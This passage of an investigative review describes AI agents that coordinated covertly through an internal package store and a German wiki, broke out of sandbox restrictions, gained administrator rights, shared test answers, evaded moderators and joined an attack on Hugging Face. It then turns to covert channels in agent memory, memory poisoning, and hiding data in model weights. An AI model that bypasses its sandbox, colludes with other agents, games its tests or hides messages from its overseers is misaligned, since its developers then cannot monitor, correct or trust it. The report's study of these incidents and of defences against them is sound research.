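Although the posts were readable, the investigators struggled to interpret individual ones without a lot of surrounding context, while agents on the board seemed to understand them immediately. Under the measure proposed by Anwar and colleagues, some of these posts might show a steganographic gap even though nobody had disguised them, much like the delivery agents' talk of Tuesdays.

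Intent is the easiest question to settle here. Before posting its first message, PHASEONE10841 wrote in its reasoning that it could communicate through the names. It was deliberately writing to strangers and hoped for an answer.

### How the investigators counted

Most of the published numbers come from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The company set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They state that they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions.

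They report about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the board that began on 8 July, up to the end of 13 July. The May and June board was outside their remit, and neither their report nor OpenAI's gives a total for it.

The count of messages comes from a copy of the part of the store where the main board was. It held about 20 million entries, of which some 1.2 million began with two letters that agents used to mark their posts. After joining up the pieces of files, the investigators sorted the posts by their wording:

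| Type of post, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The count of agents comes from a search of the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. The search found 1,196 runs that mentioned the board's location, so the count may include some agents that read the board without posting.

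An earlier selection of transcripts nearly misled the investigators. On their second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack, but OpenAI found that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 was much more complete. The investigators took 100 messages at random and found the agent behind 99 of them. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they had a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. OpenAI estimates that this part of the store held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through Artifactory in the period.

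Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. One agent mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

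Some findings are much better supported than others. The totals for agents and messages came from fairly simple text searches that anyone with the same data could repeat. The figure of 700 agents in the attack is less certain because it depends on an AI model's classification of the transcripts. Claims about why agents joined are weaker still, since they rely on AI summaries that the investigators could only spot-check.

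### Tasks that no model had solved

Agents that were stuck wrote the first note in May and the first message on the main July board. OpenAI found the same pattern across the whole board. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

A task that no model has solved may still have a solution. According to Fortune (2026), ExploitGym's creators only suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite the creators' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into with the intended flaw, which is more than OpenAI's 22%. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's grader checked only whether an agent had the right flag, not how the agent got it. The company's count of solved tasks could therefore include some that have no proper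 solution.

An unsolvable task can lead an agent to a message board because a stuck agent keeps looking for other approaches, while one that solves its task submits the answer and stops. OpenAI had let some of these agents reason for much longer than its customers' agents can, and the more reasoning it allowed, the more likely an agent was to use the board. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate because stuck agents also run for longer. Being stuck was far from sufficient, since the 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

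### What staff saw, and when

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the boards before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Runs continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
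| 5 July | A failed store, with signs that agents had administrator rights | Rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the store's accounts | Began to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The late-May sighting came about eight weeks before the stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the two earliest signs when OpenAI's report came out.

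One reason for the delay is that the team that saw the board in May was not the one that handled the outage in July, and the leaders of the July response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. They fixed the security flaw, restored the service and restarted the tests, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary intrusion. But the agents that resumed work on 7 July had the same motives as before, and nobody had asked what else in the store they could use. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

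Time pressure may have contributed. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees raised concerns with top executives months before the incident. The executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Staff might therefore have been reluctant to stop a run, but this doesn't show that anyone let the release date affect how they handled the message board.

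None of the agents alerted a person to what the others were doing, either. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so, and it found between three and six. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why leading AI companies don't analyse their agents' logs, which he considered a basic part of monitoring. OpenAI did run automated reviews of agents' reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. For most of two months, no system checked for the messages, although they were readable and in a store that OpenAI controlled.

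OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary on the company's website says they "should have".

### Changes to the store

The repairs of 5 and 6 July targeted the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. Staff removed the shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could send, but agents could still create directories.

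On 20 July, 69 days after the note about the protein file, OpenAI went much further. Responders disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, which the company later removed from that environment. OpenAI required every research workload of this kind to run in a microVM and at first cut off all outgoing network traffic from these workloads.

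Removing the store closed the channel, but agents that write software still need a source of packages. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk agents can still reach, so that agents can't use them to bypass the sandbox. A service that meets this aim might still serve as a message board, because two agents that can both write to it could exchange messages without bypassing the sandbox. Giving each sandbox its own temporary copy of the packages would prevent this, but would use more storage and be somewhat slower.

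OpenAI is also setting escalation rules for a list of behaviours that now includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. For the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. If the alert on 27 June had counted as that severe, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

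The company is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Teaching models to stop or ask for help may do the most to prevent new boards, because many of the tasks on the old one had never been solved.

Agents that lose access to one store can still leave messages and files elsewhere. During the same days in July, some agents exchanged files through outside services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also been posting notes for roughly two months on a German programming wiki, which the company could not take offline.

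## Public websites used as shared stores

The German wiki was DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen announced that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, most of them on DseWiki. Their collusion.wiki report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, dates the agents' first known attempt to edit a public wiki to 11 May. That was one day before another of OpenAI's agents asked for a protein file in the company's package store.

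The agents first managed to post on DseWiki on 24 May, starting with lists of links useful for their tasks. On 2 June a moderator removed the lists as spam, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 16 June the agents started to address one another directly, and made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July about a different topic.

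### A timed test

OpenAI had given the agents a research task with a time limit. The researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. The agents had to answer questions by searching the web, and the questions were often about obscure statistics, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. OpenAI meant the agents to read websites but not to write on them.

A task usually had five questions, which the agent received one at a time. In one example, the agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. It then had to wait 43 and a half minutes without knowing what came next, though it could keep searching and running experiments. After that, it had 65 seconds to answer the second question.

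This timetable made a message board very useful, because sixty-five seconds is little time to find an unfamiliar statistic but enough to copy one. An agent that had already seen the second question could post it with an answer, and an agent still waiting for its second question could read both. This works only if agents get the same questions. Many apparently did, since they asked each other for answers and pooled their results.

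Some agents also tried to predict which questions they would get or find out when their runs would end. On 20 June an agent described a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

### How outsiders traced the posts

The researchers found the wiki in late August while looking for other stray agents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*. They had asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to suggest kinds of websites where agents might be able to leave text, and then searched the most likely ones.

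Wikis normally keep old versions of pages, so the researchers could rebuild most of what the moderator had deleted. DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and a few pages are permanently lost. The researchers published the rest as an archive that anyone can download or browse by date, page or agent name. They removed personal information and left out everything written by people, except the moderators' deletions.

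The archive contains what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it, which only OpenAI has. Outsiders can therefore establish that one agent gave another an answer, but they can only guess whether either agent considered this cheating. The investigators of the package store had both the agents' posts and their reasoning.

The researchers believed that the agents were OpenAI's mainly because the agents said so and because about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits on the wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reported. Neither reason is strong alone, since models can be wrong about who made them and anyone can rent space on Azure. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

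Several other conclusions, including the number of agents, are still inferences. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names among the posts, but the agents chose these names themselves, so an agent may have used more than one name or shared a name with others.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI discovered the board in June and shut it down. The wiki publicly logs its visitors' internet addresses. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, a day before the edits stopped, and 33 of them were logged on 26 June. Staff probably found the board and intervened. But the test might have been due to finish then anyway, and the burst in July came after the supposed shutdown.

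The researchers also believe these agents were a different group from the ones that used the package store and attacked Hugging Face. This seems right, because the two groups had different tasks and the wiki agents had permission to read the web, whereas the others had to break out to reach it.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to choose the same forgotten wiki. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have been training the model on these runs, which would have taught later agents where to look. This is plausible, since training had probably strengthened the same habit in the package-store agents. However, the agents could also have found the wiki independently by searching for the same kind of site in the same way.

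### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki in the more than ten weeks between the first visits from its addresses and the researchers' announcement. Its report of 26 August on the Hugging Face attack does not explicitly mention the wiki. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that officials had known for weeks and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison calls this denial "quite narrow", and it doesn't address whether anyone else resisted.

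He could not see why a company would cover something up when the evidence was on public websites. But the posts had been public all summer and nobody outside OpenAI had reported what they were, so silence might have seemed safe. It may also be that nobody at OpenAI deliberately decided to hide the incident, and that the people dealing with Hugging Face just put it aside.

On 9 September OpenAI said that, in a broader review of its agents' activity, it had not yet found anything else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack. This may well be true. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe the posts as falling short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. But OpenAI did not directly answer their questions about how many sites its agents had used or whether it was contacting the owners. It promised a framework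 for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Later that month it published a report on such incidents, which Stewartson's *“Swarms of Rogue Agents” Means MALWARE* (2026) links to.

### How many other sites?

Within hours of the announcement, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He and other volunteers later traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

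By 9 September Reuters had seen findings from six individuals or groups. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, had found messages on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group had 23 that it considered credible. Reuters could not check every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than 10 sites. Most had found the same core of wikis, text-sharing sites and link-shortening services run by two universities.

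The new finds were mostly small. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki set up by a high-school teacher and had exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question on text-sharing sites. *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, from Zenity Labs, part of a security company, reports the largest published addition, about 1,000 further messages on four more services. DseWiki, with nearly 17,000 edits, is still by far the biggest board that outsiders have found.

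The investigators may also have been counting different things. Nolan reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with somebody's access key. Those queries show that agents were active, but not necessarily that they were writing to each other. A count of every site with traces of agents will be higher than a count of only the sites where agents exchanged messages.

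If an unusual string of characters appeared on DseWiki and on another site in the same week of June, the same group of agents probably wrote both, because the researchers did not publish the data until September and a copycat would have had nothing to copy. A similar username or an Azure address is weaker evidence of a link. Axios notes that most of the sites the volunteers found had not been traced to any company.

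The overlap between different people's search results is weak evidence that little is left to find, because many of the searches started from the German posts. They were good at finding agents with the same tasks and habits, but would probably miss a group that wrote in another style about something else. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Writing to agents while they run

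Investigators of DseWiki read messages that were already two or three months old. In October, another group of independent researchers found agents that were still running and wrote to them.

*We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes many agents that ran on Tencent's cloud between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were using Alibaba's map service, Amap, to try to answer everyday questions about places in China, such as which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. They made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap and sometimes tried to get past its protections. The researchers called them a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence that the agents were coordinating in real time.

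The researchers published a preliminary report on 4 October. They then noticed a message, in one of the online drop boxes where the agents had been keeping results, that seemed to show agents had read the report. So they added text to the report that human visitors could not see but an agent fetching the page would. The text advertised a service that would look up web data for agents. Agents could send in requests, which another agent with a computer would supposedly carry out. The researchers actually ran the service themselves, with the help of a Claude agent, so they could question whoever wrote in.

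Several agents replied. On 7 October, the researchers asked one which model it was, and whether and where it was communicating with other agents. Within seven minutes it answered that it was an automated research agent checking the number of entrance labels for a tourist attraction on the map, but it ignored both questions. The researchers gave it a count of six labels and asked about its computer environment, telling it to leave out anything confidential. It replied that the count matched what it had found independently and that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox, but it declined to give technical details, citing security.

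Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time outsiders had communicated with a running fleet of this kind. The exchange shows that a public web page can carry a message to working agents, and that agents may answer a stranger who offers something they need. They can also be selective about what they tell that stranger. This agent also checked the answer it was given against its own.

The replies are much weaker evidence about the fleet itself. An agent may not know which model it runs on, and some in this fleet identified themselves as Claude, probably wrongly. The agent quoted above never said whether it was talking to others, so its reply isn't evidence either way. The researchers found little coordination in the agents' traces and had reported this before the exchange, as Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026) shows.

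The agents that replied may also have differed from the rest of the fleet, because only those that read the page and wanted help would have written in. The researchers offered to do part of the agents' work, so the study can't show how agents treat a message that offers them nothing. Once agents had read a report about themselves, their later behaviour couldn't show how agents act when they don't know they are being watched.

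### A page that anyone can read and nobody watches

The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) calls DseWiki a "covert message board". An AI wrote the entry, which puts the events in the wrong year, so the label is weak evidence that the site was covert. Applying the four questions gives a more complicated answer.

OpenAI did not permit the exchange, and its sandbox was supposed to keep the agents apart. The wiki's own rules may have allowed the edits, since wikis generally invite visitors to edit, but the sandbox's rules are the ones that matter here.

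It is harder to settle whether the medium was meant for messages, but the agents do seem to have used a covert channel. Shirey's definition refers to what the architects of the system intended, and OpenAI's engineers provided web access for looking things up, whereas the agents used it to write. The relevant system seems to be the sandbox rather than the wiki, because the barrier that the agents got past belonged to the sandbox. Somebody who looks only at the wiki could still reasonably conclude that the agents made ordinary posts without permission and that the channel was not covert, because a wiki, unlike a package store, exists so that people can leave text for one another.

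The agents did little to hide their messages, though some disguised their authorship by impersonating the site's moderators. The board went unnoticed because hardly anyone visited it. More people could have read DseWiki than OpenAI's internal store, but none of them was responsible for checking it for messages between AI agents.

Agents were clearly communicating on purpose from 16 June, when they began to address one another. The lists of links posted in May could have been meant for other agents, or an agent could have been saving them for its own later use.

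In the October exchange, by contrast, the researchers hid their invitation from human readers. They wrote it on their own page, so they needed no permission. Whether the agents had permission to reply depends on their operator's instructions, which are not public.

### Moderator, developer and outsiders

DseWiki's moderator was the first person to notice the posts, and was deleting them 19 days before anyone from OpenAI appears to have visited. But the early posts were lists of links, which look much like ordinary spam. The moderator could only delete pages, and the agents adapted. On 19 June one of them noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, warned the others, and saved a copy under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

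OpenAI could have done far more, because only it could read the agents' reasoning, and it could stop their runs instead of cleaning up after them. If OpenAI caused the edits to end on 22 June, it seems to have acted quickly once its staff saw the wiki, but by then the agents had been posting there for four weeks. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman in September that the company had not been in touch. He said the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, and he blamed the people and organisations behind the agents, not the AI.

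The outside researchers came to DseWiki about two months after most of the posts, too late to stop anything. But they published what they found, so other people could check it and use it to search further. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. If it had, the owners of the smaller sites might have learned about the agents in June.

In *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a researcher at the security company Cisco Talos describes the activity of OpenAI's swarms as "fully traceable through public records". That is too strong for DseWiki, where some of the deleted pages are gone. Traceability also depends on what a site's operator keeps and publishes. DseWiki kept old edits and published its visitors' addresses, but a site that did neither could have hosted the same conversation without leaving any record for outsiders to find.

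## Agent memory that outlasts a session

OpenAI's agents had to find the package store and the German wiki themselves, but developers also give agents a lasting store on purpose. Without one, an agent starts every session from nothing. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that retries on Monday the fix that crashed the program on Friday. A memory helps because it lets one session change what a later session does. A covert channel between sessions relies on that same influence, so it is hard to prevent without making the memory less useful.

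### Four kinds of memory

Researchers usually divide agent memory into four kinds, named after kinds of human memory. The table uses an example adapted from Du to show what each kind might hold when a user keeps correcting how an agent writes dates.

| Kind | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working | What the agent is dealing with now, in its context | The user's latest correction |
| Episodic | What happened | The user corrected a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February |
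| Semantic | General knowledge | The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY |
| Procedural | How to do something | A saved script that writes dates in that format |

Working memory ends with the session, but the other three can outlast it, often as ordinary files. According to *Memorix* (2026), the harness loads a project's main rule files in full before the agent starts. For skills, which are saved procedures, it loads only the names and descriptions, and the agent fetches the rest of a skill if it seems relevant. The agent sees other files only if it opens them. A line in a rule file can therefore influence almost every later session on a project.

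### How a preference reaches a later session

The date preference might travel like this:

1. The user corrects a date, and a language model writes a note of the correction.
2. After several corrections, the model summarises its notes as "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".
3. The memory system embeds the summary, which means turning it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores both.
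4. Three weeks later, the user asks a new session for a delivery schedule. The system retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request, and puts the preference into the agent's context.
5. The agent writes 3 April as 03/04.

The corrections were not in the new session, which relied on one sentence that a model wrote. That sentence may leave out a condition, such as that the user wanted this format only for British clients.

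*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how Mem0, an open-source memory system, shows the model related old memories whenever it writes new ones. If a user mentions a new door code, the code may appear in that day's summary, and a week later in a profile the model writes from that summary. Deleting the user's original message would leave both copies in place.

### When influence becomes a covert channel

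The date preference is not a covert channel, because the developer built the memory to carry preferences and the user wants this one carried. An entry naming the user's clients would be different if a rival firm's agent shared the store and could read the entry.

A channel can also form inside a permitted memory if an entry contains something extra that the rules forbid. This is Lampson's legitimate channel, like the customer's bill. In both cases, a later session must act as the receiver and extract the information from the entry, whether or not it counts as a separate party. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) instructed models to hide content in their answers and found that it reached a later session intact in about a fifth of trials. Of the losses that occurred after the content was hidden, the largest came when memory was written.

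Sessions can also influence one another when nobody is trying to communicate. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve several users from one memory. In one example, a hospital database user explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months. The agent stored this definition and later applied it, without saying so, to a colleague who meant the calendar year. Such carry-over spoiled 57% to 71% of the test tasks. Those rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose habits that would cause errors and tested them on related questions. They also used GPT-4o, an old model. Still, a strange answer that traces back to another user's session is weak evidence that anyone meant to communicate.

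Memory poisoning is a different problem, in which an attacker plants an instruction or a false fact so that a later agent will act on it. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a forged invoice into its memory and pays the attacker weeks later. The agent that pays is a victim and doesn't need to recognise a message, whereas the receiver in a covert channel has to learn something but need not act on it. Poisoning already happens outside laboratories. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (Zang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites cases that Microsoft documented, in which hidden instructions told assistants to remember promotional preferences.

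Forbidding an agent to act on an untrusted memory entry while still letting it read the entry stops a forged payment but not a leak. Hu and colleagues state that their design does not guarantee that readable memories stay confidential. Researchers have tested most memory defences against poisoning, so a low rate of successful attacks is only indirect evidence of how well these defences block covert channels.

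### Recording who wrote each entry

An entry's wording is a poor guide to its provenance (where it came from). *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an agent reads a web page and saves a note in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own work. Several designs therefore have the harness attach a provenance label when the agent writes the entry, and never infer trust from the text.

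Hu and colleagues propose a system, not yet built, that would label each memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and what it may be used to justify. A summary would get the lowest level of trust among its sources, and only the owner could raise that level.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Radhika Motwani (2026) tested whether a model's own caution is enough once it can see such labels. She gave six models a simulated office job lasting 60 sessions and planted 150 entries for each model over five runs, such as a false bank account for a supplier. In one version, the model could see which entries were untrusted. In another, the harness also refused to act on an untrusted entry until a simulated user confirmed it. The table shows the share of planted entries that later caused a wrong action.

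| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone worked well for four of the models, but a developer can't assume that they will work on the next model. The remaining 5% for Llama came from the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of the bad requests, the figure rose to 15%. Real attackers would probably do better than these results suggest, because the planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence.

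Even with no attacker, enforcement lowered the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for all six models, from 89–100% without labels. The figure was the same for every model because 15 of the 105 requests depended on a new fact from outside, such as a supplier's real bank account, and each such fact required one exchange with the user. The system then treated the fact as the user's own, so the number of exchanges depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how often it uses them.

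Showing labels without enforcing them hindered the most cautious models more, and they completed only 70–75% of requests without the user's help. When the user answered an agent's question, the system merged the answer with untrusted entries on the same subject. This made the answer untrusted too, so the agent asked again.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) found that four other defences had much smaller side effects, using at most 4.5% more tokens with no detectable loss of accuracy. But one of them, a provenance check, treated every message as the user's own and never blocked anything, so its lack of side effects is not informative. Another asked a model to drop suspicious memories, and it withheld at least one memory on about 15% of questions. An audit of 50 such decisions found good reason for only 2.

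Knowing an entry's source also isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. Zang and colleagues found that quarantining entries from untrusted sources stopped nearly all poisoning that arrived through tools, but did little against poisoning through users' messages. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), ranking untrusted entries lower in searches could also shut out legitimate outside evidence if the penalty was strong enough to have an effect. A filter that screened the text instead caught 83% of injected instructions but none of 360 plain false statements.

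### Separating users and tasks

An entry that a session can't retrieve can't carry anything to it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, state the requirement formally. If a requester π sends a query *q* to a memory *M*, the search *R* must satisfy

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

where scope(m) is the set of parties allowed to see entry *m*. In other words, a search may return only what the requester has permission to see. A summary that combines several users' entries needs a further check, since it may reveal something that one of them could not have looked up.

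Commercial systems already do much to separate one customer's memories from another's. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to a user's account. Mem0 keeps everyone's memories in the same database and uses identifiers to filter what each search returns. Such filters matter because a search of pooled memory can return one user's entries to another, as happened in tests with invented users that Lin and colleagues describe. Separate stores or ownership checks could block the leak.

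Separation between one user's tasks is less common. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it examined. If somebody uses an agent for medical letters on Monday and a job application on Tuesday, account-level separation doesn't keep the medical entries out of the job application. A developer could give each task its own memory, but then the agent would have to relearn the date preference for each task. Teams that share an agent so it can learn from all of them would lose even more of the benefit of memory.

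### Rewriting entries and keeping fewer of them

A system can also rewrite each interaction before storing it. Yang and colleagues had a model do this, keeping the facts and removing personal conventions. In a simulated office chat, the share of spoiled tasks fell from 57% to 6%. On two hospital databases, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The hospital agent stored program code along with its notes, and the rewriting left the code largely unchanged. For example, a user's habit of rounding costs to whole numbers could remain in the program after the model had removed it from the note.

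Rewriting may also destroy a hidden message, as wartime censors could by rewording a telegram, and a system that summarises only for convenience still gets some of this protection. But rewriting also removes useful details. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured the loss when an agent's experience is replaced by its own short note. A chain of eight agents did about as well as one agent had after roughly four lives in the test worlds. A note by an agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss, so the shortness of the notes was probably not the main problem.

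A memory system can store less information without becoming much less useful. Zang and colleagues found that Mem0 retained about 37% of the information in test conversations and a rival system, LangMem, retained about 75%, but an agent answered about 53% of questions correctly with either one. Poisoning succeeded 33% of the time with Mem0 and 47% with LangMem. The systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that storing less made Mem0 harder to poison.

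Limiting how long entries last gives later sessions less time to find them. In Motwani's tests, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. With this defence, three models lost needed details in 1–4% of requests, up from none without it.

Deleting an entry early is harder because later summaries contain copies of it. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message then makes all memories derived from it unreadable, including those in old backups. In their largest test, an attacker with the stored files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none after key destruction.

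It also erases a lot of innocent material. If a user deletes each message with probability *p*, a memory written from *f* messages survives with probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

When *p* is 1%, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 130 has a 27% chance. The measured results were close to this. Deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of memories when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73% when it summarised whole sessions. The system can write the lost memories again from what remains, but this takes more calls to the model.

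### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow control combines labels with rules about where labelled data may go. The rules defend against poisoning by keeping untrusted data from controlling an action. In the design by Hu and colleagues, the agent could read the forged invoice, but the harness would refuse the payment because the account number came from the invoice. To block a covert channel, the rules have to keep private data from unauthorized readers, even if those readers take no action.

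The record that Ameur and colleagues use for deletion could serve this purpose. They prove that a memory that doesn't descend from a message cannot depend on it, as long as the original inputs are independent of one another and the system records everything the writer saw. The proof doesn't rely on how the text looks, so it also covers information hidden in the wording. A developer could therefore keep every descendant of one client's data out of another client's sessions without first finding a hidden message.

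But most memories soon derive from something private. A system can restrict fewer of them by recording only the sources that seem to have influenced each entry. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives each such link a weight and ignores weak ones. It stopped every poisoning attack in a simplified test and added less than a millisecond per operation. If a model copies a detail from a source that the system judged unimportant, though, the record won't show the link, and a deliberately hidden detail might be especially easy to miss.

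Even a complete record covers only what passes through the memory system. In one study that Lin and colleagues describe, researchers gave agents harmful goals and turned off their memory feature. Some of the agents left those goals in shared files for later agents.

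## Data hidden in a model's weights

Agents can also share model files, which outlast any session and are far larger than a memory file. They have room for unrelated data because they contain a very large number of weights and often store each one more precisely than the model needs.

*GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual 32-bit format for a model's weights. One bit gives a weight's sign, eight give its exponent, or rough size, and 23 give its fraction, which fills in the detail. Changing the last bit of the fraction alters the weight by about one part in eight million at most, and replacing the last sixteen alters it by less than 1%. Someone could therefore hide data in these bits with little effect on how the model behaves.

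Small changes to many weights at once also do little harm, because a model sums many weighted inputs at each step and the errors tend to cancel out. One spare bit in each of a billion weights can hold 125 megabytes of hidden data, enough for more than a hundred long novels in plain text.

### The capacity studies of 2023

Two papers from 2023 measured how many bits of each weight can be overwritten before a model's accuracy drops. In both, researchers trained models to sort 15,356 malicious programs into ten families, then replaced the low-order bits of the weights with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They replaced one more bit per weight at a time, measuring accuracy after each step.

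Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, tested three neural networks by replacing some of the 32 bits in each weight. A small, simple network began at 84% accuracy and stayed above 80% with 21 bits replaced, while an image-style network tolerated 22. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, classified every test program correctly with 24 bits replaced, but its accuracy fell steeply at 25. By then, the replaced bits included each weight's whole fraction and part of its exponent.

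The transformer had about 176 million weights, or more than 11,000 for every program in the data. A network this large for its task probably has more room for hidden data than one that needs most of its weights. At 24 bits per weight, the total is about 527 megabytes. The paper reports more than 3.92 gigabytes, but it seems to have counted bits as bytes.

*On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to ten types of model. Bits counted as spare until accuracy had fallen by about 1%. The table shows some of the results.

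| Model | Weights | Spare bits out of 32 | Total room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,560 | 22 | 7 KB |
| Support vector machine | 26,703 | 27 | 90 KB |
| Small neural network | 34,148 | 19 | 81 KB |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 1.1 million | 24 | 3.4 MB |
| VGG16, an image network | 14.7 million | 20 | 36.8 MB |
| InceptionV3, layers trained for this task | 2.1 million | 25 | 6.6 MB |
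| InceptionV3, layers trained earlier | 21.8 million | 14 | 38.2 MB |

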